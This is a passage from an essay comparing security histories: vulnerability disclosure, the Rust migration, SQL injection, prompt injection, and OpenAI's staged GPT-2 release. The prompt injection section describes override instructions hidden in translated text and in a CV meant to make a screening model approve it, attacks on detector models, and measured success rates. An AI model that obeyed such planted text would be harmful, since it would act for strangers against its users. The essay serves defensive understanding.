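When Rescorla pooled all the data and ignored biases that exaggerated any decline, he estimated a half-life of about three years, meaning that half the remaining flaws would be found in that time. Even then, publishing was not clearly worthwhile, because economists count future harm as smaller than the same harm today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, publishing was worthwhile only if a discovery by attackers would do about 12% more damage than publication. Rescorla doubted that it would, since secret attacks tend to be discovered within weeks.

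Two replies to Rescorla on a cryptography mailing list addressed weak points in his model. Ariel Waissbein of Core Security argued that the benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and develops conclusive solutions, which a count of individual flaws leaves out. Birger Toedtmann objected that Rescorla had ignored automated, large-scale attacks. The model assumes that a few people exploit a secret flaw by hand. If a worm as fast as Slammer had used a secret flaw, no machines would have been patched against it, and C_priv could have been enormous.

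Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, thought the data were the problem. ICAT often failed to record which old versions of a program contained a flaw, so estimates of the flaw's age were unreliable. For *Milk or Wine* (2006) they chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first and kept a public record of every change. They collected 140 flaws that people had reported over seven and a half years and searched old versions of the code by hand to find when each had first appeared.

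They found that 62% of the flaws were already there when the study began in May 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a drop too large to put down to chance. Using a statistical model of the reports, they estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws by the end of the study. It took at least 2.6 years for half of them to surface, close to Rescorla's most favourable estimate.

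The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both results are consistent with a slow depletion of vulnerabilities. Rescorla could not rule out that there was none, while Ozment and Schechter detected it with better data. They had picked a system whose developers worked unusually hard at security, reasoning that if it showed no improvement, there would be little hope for anyone else. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about Windows. They also could not measure how hard people had searched, and reports would fall in the same way if researchers lost interest in old code.

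This last problem affects every count of flaws. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined a decade of vulnerabilities and concluded that factors outside the software influenced the rate of discovery much more than its quality did. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people fixing flaws in Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of fixes. In OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, a higher count of flaws reflected better care. After a serious flaw called Heartbleed became public in 2014, the developers tripled their monthly changes to the code, made it much simpler, and found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016.

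The longest test of the dispute supports Ozment and Schechter on old code. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added 1,630 flaws in the Firefox web browser from 2011 to 2020. Both programs became more secure with age as developers repaired flaws one at a time, but the repairs did little to improve how people wrote new code. Today's developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors, and in both projects they kept making similar mistakes, especially in handling memory.

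### A change of language

Languages that prevent memory mistakes are older than the Morris worm, but most manage memory while the program runs, which made them too slow or too unpredictable for the core of an operating system. Programmers therefore kept using C and its successor C++. Rust, a language that Mozilla sponsored and released in its first stable version in 2015, removed much of the reason to do so. Its compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, rejects code that might use memory after giving it up. Ordinary Rust code also checks that every access to a buffer stays within its limits, so if a programmer gets the length of an input wrong, the program stops instead of overwriting neighbouring memory.

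This is a structural fix for the memory-handling flaw that the Morris worm, Code Red, Slammer and Blaster all exploited. It doesn't stop a web shop from showing a customer someone else's order, because a program can make that mistake while handling its memory correctly.

Google began to support Rust for Android's own code in 2021. It moved new development to Rust and other memory-safe languages such as Java and Kotlin, and left most of the existing code in place, including many millions of lines of C and C++. Memory mistakes made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, and in 2025 Google reported that the share had dropped below 20%. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall just because other flaws had become more common.

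Changing only the new code made so much difference, according to Google, because most memory flaws are in recently written or changed code, and older code becomes safer as people find and repair its flaws. Ozment and Schechter saw the same pattern in OpenBSD. While routine repair made the old code safer, the new language stopped programmers from adding more memory flaws.

Google adopted Rust in Android 33 years after the Morris worm. Four years later, memory mistakes still made up almost a fifth of the vulnerabilities in Android, one of the best-funded software projects in the world. Many other projects are still mostly C and C++. The delay was partly technical, because nobody had a practical replacement for C in an operating system until well into the 2010s. But Microsoft could have banned the unsafe routines, or left its web server switched off by default, at any time in the 1990s.

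### Who paid for the lessons

On the favourable reading of this history, attacks forced a change that nothing else had. Security specialists had warned about buffer overflows for years, but customers went on buying software for its features. Code Red and another worm, Nimda, changed that in 2001. After Nimda, the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to consider replacing IIS, and a few months later Gates wrote his memo. Because it had many users, Microsoft also received a steady supply of reports, which it could use to work out what to ban, scan for and switch off.

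The less favourable reading is that the change came late and users bore the cost of the delay. Moore, Shannon and Brown cite an industry estimate that Code Red and its successors cost more than $2.6 billion, a figure that deserves the same caution as the estimates after 1988. They found that home users and small businesses made up a large share of the victims. Nineteen research universities in a published survey spent an average of almost $300,000 each recovering from Blaster and its variants over five weeks. ACM Queue describes a company whose developers spent hours looking for a bug in their own product while more than 100 of their customers' payment systems stopped working. A colleague then told them about the worm. Software licences generally excluded the maker's liability for such losses, so Microsoft bore little of this cost directly.

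Rescorla set aside the idea that public embarrassment pushes companies to write safer software, because he knew of no good data for it and had heard of companies that didn't respond. Microsoft's history fits his doubts fairly well. Years of ordinary reports and bulletins did not make the company stop work on Windows. It took worms that millions of people heard about on the news.

The worms mainly put pressure on Microsoft to change and provided much less new information. Spafford and others had explained the danger of unchecked input more than a decade before Code Red, and eEye had told Microsoft about the specific flaw before anyone exploited it. The outbreaks did teach researchers some things, such as how fast a worm could spread and how few owners would install a patch. But most of what Microsoft put into its new procedure was already known in 2001, and a willing company could have adopted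 it before Code Red infected 359,000 machines.

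## SQL injection and prompt injection

A buffer overflow works because a computer runs something that an attacker sent it as data. SQL injection and prompt injection have the same root cause. SQL injection lets an outsider insert commands into the queries that a website sends to its database. It became public in 1998, and programmers have had a structural fix since at least 2004. Prompt injection lets an outsider insert instructions into the text that a language model reads. It got its name in September 2022, and nobody has found an equivalent fix.

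### A customer named O'Brien

Most websites keep their records in a database and query it in SQL, a language of short written commands. Suppose a web shop lets its staff look up customers by surname. The program contains a command with a gap in it, roughly "find the customer whose name is '...'", and pastes whatever the staff type into the gap. This works for Smith, but when someone types O'Brien, the database reads the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark. It treats O as the whole name and "Brien" as the next part of the command, which isn't valid SQL, so the page shows an error.

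Nobody has attacked the shop, but the error shows that the database reads anything after the apostrophe as a command. Someone who knows SQL could type a valid command there, and the database would carry it out with the same permissions as the shop's own program. Those usually include reading every customer's record and often include changing or deleting records.

One remedy is to clean the input, for example by removing apostrophes. In a 2024 alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI called such techniques brittle and hard to enforce, and warned that attackers can often get around them. Programmers have to remember to clean every input that goes into a command, and to foresee every trick attackers might use.

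A parameterised query makes the cleaning unnecessary. The program sends the database the command with a marker where the name belongs. The database works out what the command will do before it takes in the name, which it then compares with the names on file. The command is fixed by then, so neither O'Brien nor a page of SQL can change it, and the programmer doesn't need to foresee any attack.

### A flaw that outlived its fix

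Jeff Forristal, a hacker who wrote as rain.forest.puppy, described SQL injection in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, which the magazine Phrack published on Christmas Day 1998. Few websites had a full SQL database at the time, he later told eSecurity Planet. Criminals took about ten years to exploit the flaw widely, an IBM researcher told eWeek (2009). They then automated their attacks, and the Pwnie Awards, the security community's half-joking annual prizes, cited reports of more than half a million websites compromised in a single year.

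The warning therefore came very early, when the flaw put little at risk, and MySQL, a popular free database, offered the fix four years before the mass attacks. Most website owners acted on neither, and by about 2010, when attacks peaked, SQL had become a core part of many websites, few of which were protected.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues software flaws for the US government, ranked SQL injection second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third a year earlier. The ranking drew on 39,080 vulnerabilities published in the year to June 2025, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025). The security researcher Scott Helme counted 3,758 cases of SQL injection among them, almost one in ten. GCVE, a European vulnerability database, lists nearly 29,000 cases in all.

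OWASP, a web security non-profit, gives a milder picture. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which draws on tests of more than 2.8 million applications, moved injection flaws as a group from third place to fifth and described SQL injection as rare but severe. These findings are compatible because MITRE counts each flawed product once, however few people use it, while OWASP measures the share of applications with the flaw. Many of the products in the recent records are plugins, add-ons that anyone can write for software such as WordPress. The Stack reported that Patchstack, which specialises in WordPress plugins, registered 7,007 vulnerabilities in 2025, far more than Microsoft or Google. Attackers may also have become less interested in SQL injection, since it is missing from the ten weaknesses that MITRE (2025) ranked highest among flaws with known attacks.

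A rare flaw can still do great damage. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used SQL injection to break into MOVEit, a file-exchange program used by organisations. The maker issued patches for three critical vulnerabilities between 31 May and 15 June, but data can be stolen quickly. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites a count by the security company Emsisoft of 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people.

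The flaw persists mainly because the fix is optional. Beginners think first of pasting text into a command, and this works in every test with ordinary names. SQL has no equivalent of the compilers that reject unsafe memory handling. Parameters also can stand only for a value, such as a surname, and not for the name of a table or column, so programmers sometimes have to build part of a command by hand. CISA and the FBI put most of the blame on manufacturers, writing that customers were "bearing the brunt" of decisions to leave security out. They wanted manufacturers to make the safe method the default in their programmers' tools.

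### Instructions in the text

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside, who was known for his experiments with GPT-3, posted a harmless demonstration. He asked the model to translate a passage from English into French. The passage told the model to forget the translation and reply with a joke phrase, and GPT-3 did. Goodside then warned the model that the passage might contain tricks and told it to ignore them, but it replied with the joke again.

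The next day the programmer Simon Willison gave the flaw its name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Developers were already selling software that pasted a customer's text after their own instructions and sent the result to GPT-3, just as the careless shop program pastes a surname into a command. Willison hoped that OpenAI could offer something like a parameterised query, with one channel for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already had two fields, but people could still inject instructions through the second. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought that separate channels would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build into current language models.

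The two fields did not help because they exist only outside the model. A language model works on a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. Developers can put markers in the sequence to show where the instructions end and the data begins, and can train the model to give more weight to the instructions. But the markers are tokens too, and the model processes them with the same learned calculation as everything else. Training makes the model more likely to treat the data as data, but does not guarantee it. A database, by contrast, decides what the command is in a fixed step, and nothing in the data can change the command afterward.

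Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once thought that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). NCSC technical director David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the comparison had become dangerous, because people who know SQL injection expect a fix. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly fixed.

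David C gives the example of a recruiter's program that asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate has no access to the program and only needs it to read the CV. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the user of the system types the instructions. David C prefers to see the model as a "confused deputy", an old term for a program that someone with fewer powers tricks into using its own. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so their users can only make the trick less likely or less harmful.

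A further obstacle, which better engineering may not remove, is that people want AI systems to act on what they read. A database loses nothing by refusing to treat a surname as a command, because a surname never needs to be one. But a user may ask an assistant to deal with the requests in this morning's email, and then it needs to act on instructions in the messages. The assistant has to judge which requests the user would want it to carry out, and an attacker can try to deceive it as a swindler would deceive a human secretary.

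### Training, filters, limits and challenges

Developers have relied mostly on training to defend models against prompt injection. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that writes prompt injections, and trained it by having it compete against models that defend themselves. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in the summer of 2026. It does not make GPT-Red available to the public. According to The Hacker News (2026), an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack, which OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against the older GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that the largest gains in its safety tests of Claude Opus 5 as an agent were in resistance to prompt injection.

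Training agents on more attacks does not, by itself, seem to protect them. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, described research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Much of the larger collection was the same attack repeated.

Filters look for attacks before the model reads the text. David C points out that a filter that blocks known phrases is weak because there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction. A second model used as the detector can be attacked too, since the text can also include instructions for the detector. Willison's first post included an example of this.

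The third approach is to accept that someone will fool the model, and to limit what the model can then do. David C recommends using ordinary program code to constrain a system's actions, whatever the model produces. David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer, that a model processing text from some party should have no more powers than that party. Under this rule, a model reading a stranger's email could not send the owner's files or spend the owner's money, because the owner would not let the stranger do so.

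Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich have built a more elaborate version, called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and turns it into a plan of steps. A second model processes the untrusted text but cannot take any action. A conventional program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks steps that break the rules, such as sending a private document to an unapproved address. This resembles a parameterised query, because the plan is fixed before the untrusted text arrives. The text can still make the second model's output wrong, for example by leading it to rate a bad CV highly. The design also suits only tasks that can be planned in advance, which excludes many of the open-ended jobs that people want agents for.

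In October 2026 James Peters-Gill and colleagues extended the design to teams of agents that pass work to one another. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* reports that no attack succeeded in one set of tests. In another, the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of agents with individual safeguards, which is a small loss if the result holds outside the tests.

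Software companies also pay bounties to outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and some AI companies have copied the practice. Bounties are less useful for prompt injection than for SQL injection, because a SQL injection report leads a programmer to one faulty line, while a prompt injection report gives the developer another example to train on. Public challenges can still help show how hard an attack has become. In June 2026, Willison (2026) described one in which people emailed an AI assistant to try to make it reveal a secret. Nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts, which he took as a sign that the laboratories' training was making attacks much harder.

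### How often attacks still succeed

The assistant in that challenge ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's own tests, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026, the model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but did much worse when it operated a computer through the screen. The table lists those results beside OpenAI's later figures, which come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's (2026) *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

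| Model and month (2026) | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | coding, 200 attempts | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | operating a computer, first attempt | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | operating a computer, within 200 attempts | 79%, or 57% with extra safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | direct | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | indirect | 3.8% |
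| GPT-6 Sol, October | direct | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | indirect | 2.9% |

The two companies used different tests, so the figures do not show whose model is safer. As TechRepublic points out, they also are not the odds of a break-in at a real company, because they depend on how the testers chose their attacks.

Direct attacks now almost never work on OpenAI's models. Indirect attacks still work about once in 35 attempts, and they matter more for agents, which read web pages and emails written by strangers. OpenAI described several of its indirect tests as "saturated" once its model resisted more than 97% of attacks. That rate may reasonably please a chatbot maker, but a bank would not accept a database that executed 3% of the commands strangers typed into its search box.

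Attackers can also easily try again. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, about 25 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. This probably exaggerates the danger, because on the same assumption attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 would have reached their 79% success rate after about eight attempts, not 200. Some tasks must therefore be much harder to attack than others, and repetition helps less against those, though it clearly does help.

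Products built on these models often do worse than the models do in their makers' tests. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reported on a review of 100 agents already in use at companies, in which only 11% withstood a single hostile document. Coding agents and agents that operate computers were the most exposed. In November 2026 the security company PromptArmor published *FrontierBreach*, a set of tests modelled on office work in which attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider. PromptArmor has an interest in finding such attacks because it sells protection against them, though the laboratories have an interest in not finding them.

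### An early warning, or an ignored one

OpenAI's theory fits the first years of prompt injection fairly well. People discovered the flaw by using GPT-3 when it could only produce text. The first widespread abuse came within days, against a recruitment company's Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Pranksters made the bot reveal its instructions and announce that it would overthrow the president, which embarrassed the company, but nobody lost any data. Within a week the problem had a name and a fairly accurate diagnosis. By the following spring Willison had outlined a defence, which split the work between a model that can take actions and a model that reads untrusted text. If developers had kept language models in the laboratory until 2026, they might have first met the problem in agents with access to people's bank accounts.

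On the other reading, the warning came early but did not slow developers down. They gave models access to email, files, web browsers and company databases while the problem was still unsolved. OpenAI said little about prompt injection in its October 2025 launch announcement for Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, called this his biggest complaint about the launch. The browser did offer a mode in which the agent works without the user's logins, but OpenAI's security chief explained the risk in detail only after the launch.

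Prompt injection attacks have become more serious as AI systems have gained more powers. In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that could have let an attacker extract a company's data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described how four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, within ten days. Each team used a different method, but all four exploited the same underlying flaw. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing their own tools.

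The first reading is right that people noticed and understood the flaw much faster than they did with SQL injection. The second is more accurate about what happened next. The expected harm from prompt injection depends on how often attacks succeed and what a hijacked model can do. Training has reduced the success rate, by more than 90% for some classes of attack. But a hijacked chatbot in 2022 could only write something foolish, while a hijacked agent in 2026 may be able to read its owner's email and run programs, and companies now use far more such systems. Nobody has good figures for losses, so it is hard to say whether the total risk has gone up or down. I would not infer much from the small number of known disasters, since criminals ignored SQL injection for a decade too.

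Fixing a flaw centrally is easier for AI developers, because a handful of companies train the leading models, whereas millions of programmers had to adopt parameterised queries one by one to prevent SQL injection. That advantage does not extend to limits on an agent's powers, because the businesses that build agents mostly choose those limits themselves. Strict limits make an agent less useful, so these businesses have the same reasons to postpone the work as website owners had in 2004. David C advises that a language model may be a bad choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He expects a wave of breaches like the one around 2010 if companies build language models into most of their software without designing for prompt injection.

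## GPT-2 and GPT-3: release in stages, 2019 to 2022

People discovered prompt injection by using GPT-3, which OpenAI ran on its own computers and let outsiders use through an API. OpenAI chose this arrangement after an experiment with its previous model, GPT-2, whose weights it published in four sizes during 2019. It learned much more from GPT-3, largely because it could see a good deal of what people did with that model and very little of what they did with GPT-2.

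### Withholding GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a passage for a page or more. About half of its attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, but it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, listed four malicious uses the company could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation of other people online, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. Because of these fears, OpenAI released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion.

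OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the cybersecurity term for reporting a flaw privately. The parallel was loose because the weakness here was people's tendency to believe fluent text, which nobody could patch. OpenAI mainly hoped the delay would give AI researchers time to discuss the implications of such systems, and it admitted that some of those researchers could build an equivalent model themselves.

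OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was very unpopular. Jack Clark, who helped write the announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, recalled in *Import AI 375* (2024) that people saw it as weird marketing, a breach of academic norms, or young people making claims about a world they didn't understand. Some people defended it. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in the AI magazine The Gradient, argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a fast.ai post, made the case for release without claiming to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

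In May OpenAI announced a policy of "staged release", under which it would publish increasingly large versions and study the effects of each before publishing the next.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Published with it | Credibility score of its news stories (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | a technical paper | not tested |
| May | 355 million | sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector | 6.07 |
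| August | 774 million | a report on the release so far and a template agreement for sharing models | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | a stronger detector | 6.91 |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. It had trained all four models before the February announcement, so what it learned between stages could affect only when it released them and what it published with them.

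### What nine months of study found

OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger versions. One of these partnerships produced the credibility scores. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports them along with OpenAI's own findings.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and her co-author Miles McCain tested whether people would believe news stories that GPT-2 wrote without human help. OpenAI had each of the three larger versions write 300 continuations of the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and similar clutter, and nobody picked out the best stories. About 200 people per version read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the three ratings into the score in the table.

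The readers were easy to fool. Many noticed errors but explained them away. One rejected a story because it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but nobody said that a machine might have written the text. Increasing the model's size from 355 to 774 million parameters made a clear difference, but the gain from 774 million to 1.5 billion was small enough to be chance.

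In November OpenAI cited that small gain as a reason to release the largest version. The argument is reasonable, but it compares each model only with the one before it. A company that relied on this comparison alone could end up releasing a model far riskier than its first through a series of small increases in risk.

The detection results were discouraging. A simple program that compared words and pairs of words could tell GPT-2's text from human text 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's stronger detector, built on another language model, reached about 95% on the largest version. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in everyday use would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. If a machine wrote 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website, a detector that was 95% accurate on both machine and human text would catch 95 of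 the 100 but also wrongly flag 495 posts written by people. OpenAI concluded that websites would have to combine such detectors with human judgment and other clues, such as how fast an account posts.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, which studies terrorism, showed that GPT-2 could be misused. They fine-tuned copies on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts, and each produced propaganda that mostly kept to its ideology.

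To find out whether anyone was misusing GPT-2, OpenAI monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. Solaiman and colleagues reported some talk of misuse but no working code and no large-scale attempt. Press coverage seems to have prompted the talk, which had declined by mid-May, and the people involved understood little about machine learning. This is fair evidence about amateurs, who discuss their plans in public. It is almost no evidence about governments, several of which had experimented with GPT-2, because people who downloaded the model did not have to tell OpenAI how they used it.

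### Whether the feared misuse came, and what waiting cost

According to Clark, all the misuses OpenAI had listed eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and they did less damage than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use so far had been low-grade text published to make money, which was not on the list. He explained that he and his colleagues had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the technology, at a time when few groups had OpenAI's skills. Abuse spread once products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. Solaiman and colleagues had anticipated this in 2019, when they called easy interfaces for unskilled people a substantial threat but could not say when it would arrive.

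The forecast was therefore good about the kinds of misuse but poor about when it would happen, and delaying one model by nine months does little against a danger several years away.

Nobody measured how much the delay hurt people who wanted to use GPT-2 for good purposes. Programmers and writers were already building tools on the smaller versions, such as one that completes lines of code, and had to wait for the better ones. The partners also had to let OpenAI review their papers 30 days before submission, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing it if they shared unflattering results.

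The delay also did not keep the technology scarce for long. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Two researchers published a copy, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, decided not to publish his after talking to other researchers. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, larger models were already public. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete test case of a staged release.

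Clark suspects that the slow release encouraged some of the copying, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. This is hard to check, but the falling price of training would have ended the scarcity of such models anyway. He estimates that training GPT-2 cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and $500 five years later, and concludes that nobody can control a technology that becomes a hundred times cheaper so quickly.

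Some other developers also released their models in stages. The researchers who built GROVER, a generator of fake news, held back its largest versions at first and gave other researchers early access. Staging depends on keeping the unreleased version secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

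### GPT-3 behind an interface

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish the weights of any size of the model, but in June it gave outside developers access through an API. In a comment to a US government agency on open models, OpenAI (2024) quoted two of the reasons it had given at the time: selling access would help pay for its research, and the API would make it easier to respond to misuse.

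OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own computers, so it could correct the model for everyone at once and close an abuser's account, but it could not recall GPT-2 from people who had downloaded the weights.

OpenAI widened access slowly. A few companies, including Reddit and the study-aid maker Quizlet, tried the interface before the launch, as did researchers at the Middlebury Institute. After that, people had to sign up, and OpenAI admitted only customers it considered qualified, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. OpenAI said it would cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It reviewed what each customer planned to build and limited how much text they could generate and how fast. It let a few customers try riskier uses first. By March 2022 it felt confident enough in its monitoring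 to end the waiting list and let anyone in a supported country sign up.

### The misuse OpenAI expected and the misuse it found

According to OpenAI's 2022 account, the company had prepared for political disinformation and, with its programming model Codex, for malware, but the hundreds of actors it stopped had a much wider range of purposes, including medical spam. This is the best early evidence that real use reveals failures that testing misses.

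OpenAI capped the length of the text GPT-3 could produce because earlier propaganda campaigns had employed people to write long misleading articles. It then let a small number of customers generate longer texts in a pilot, and found that the cap had little effect on how often people broke its rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, might be the greater risk. Its original theory was sensible given past cases, and it needed customers to find out that the theory was wrong. But it needed only a few, so the episode supports careful pilots at least as strongly as it supports wide release.

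The surprise was also smaller than it first appears. OpenAI had listed spam among its fears in February 2019, and it distinguished between misuse it had not anticipated and misuse it had anticipated but in smaller amounts. Much of what it learned was therefore how common each kind of misuse was. That is still valuable, because a company has to decide where to put its staff, and it is hard to estimate in a laboratory how many people will want to sell fake remedies.

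OpenAI admitted that it had not filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data as thoroughly as it could have, because it first thought of the model as an internal research project. Solaiman and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that GPT-2 repeated the biases in its training text, so OpenAI could have learned this lesson without customers. OpenAI built programs to recognise hateful, violent and sexual text in GPT-3's output, and then used them to clean the training data for later models.

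All of this information comes from OpenAI, which did not report how many cases of each kind there were or how many it had missed. It gave no repair times and said only that it was slower where it had no clear policy. The spam harmed the people who received it, most of whom could not have known that GPT-3 had written it.

OpenAI kept monitoring how people used its later products but stopped admitting users gradually. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022 without a waiting list, and users did not have to explain what they wanted it for. Monitoring later helped OpenAI and Microsoft find and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI (2024) pointed out that it could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines.

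### The dispute of 2025

In its March 2025 post on safety, OpenAI cited its handling of GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution", which it linked to its old belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release, praised most of the post but objected to this passage, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared what it learned at each step, so the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He denied that the idea of a sudden jump had played any part.

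Documents from the time support Brundage on the motive. OpenAI's February 2019 announcement was about fake news, impersonation and spam, and did not mention a sudden jump to AGI. Clark remembers seeing in GPT-2 all the successors that OpenAI could build by making the same kind of model larger, which is close to what OpenAI now calls continuous progress. OpenAI itself took Brundage's view a year before the dispute, when its 2024 comment approved of GPT-2's staged release and praised iterative deployment "across both product releases and weight releases".

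His claim about the plan is weaker. In February OpenAI said it was not releasing the trained model and promised only to discuss the matter again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that the company had revised its stance in May, when it adopted staged release. "Outsized" is also fair in one respect. OpenAI finished the process after larger models were public, to help people who would build more powerful ones, so by then it was treating a weak system with more care than the system needed.

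Brundage's main concern was the lesson OpenAI would draw. He thought the post was setting up a burden of proof under which people who urge caution would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it OpenAI would "just keep shipping".

In February 2019 nobody could show that GPT-2 was either dangerous or safe, so OpenAI's decision depended on where it placed the burden of proof. If it had required proof of danger before holding anything back, it would have published the full model that day. If it had required proof of safety, it might never have published it, since monitoring forums cannot rule out misuse by a government. Instead, OpenAI waited, looked for evidence, and released the model when it found little sign of harm. The model turned out to be mostly harmless, but the wait was not a mistake, because OpenAI could not have known this beforehand and could not have taken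 the weights back.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, makes a similar argument in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He says the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, and that releasing in steps is useful if a company also uses it to work out when to stop. He goes too far in saying that OpenAI could still have turned GPT-2 off, because it had no control over the sizes it had already published and could only have withheld the next one. He also thinks OpenAI's strategy is mainly a business decision that safety happens to support for now.

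Clark, who worked on the same release, drew nearly the opposite lesson from it. He wrote that strong claims demand strong evidence, and that OpenAI had tested its fear of fake news but had run no experiment to back its warning about impersonation. By 2024 he had become wary of strict AI policy justified by imagined future risks. He and Brundage disagree less than this suggests, because Brundage was talking about a company's own releases and Clark mainly about law. A company can end a delay whenever it likes, but Clark worries that governments seldom give up a power once they have it. It is reasonable to ask for much less evidence before a company waits nine months than before a legislature requires a licence.

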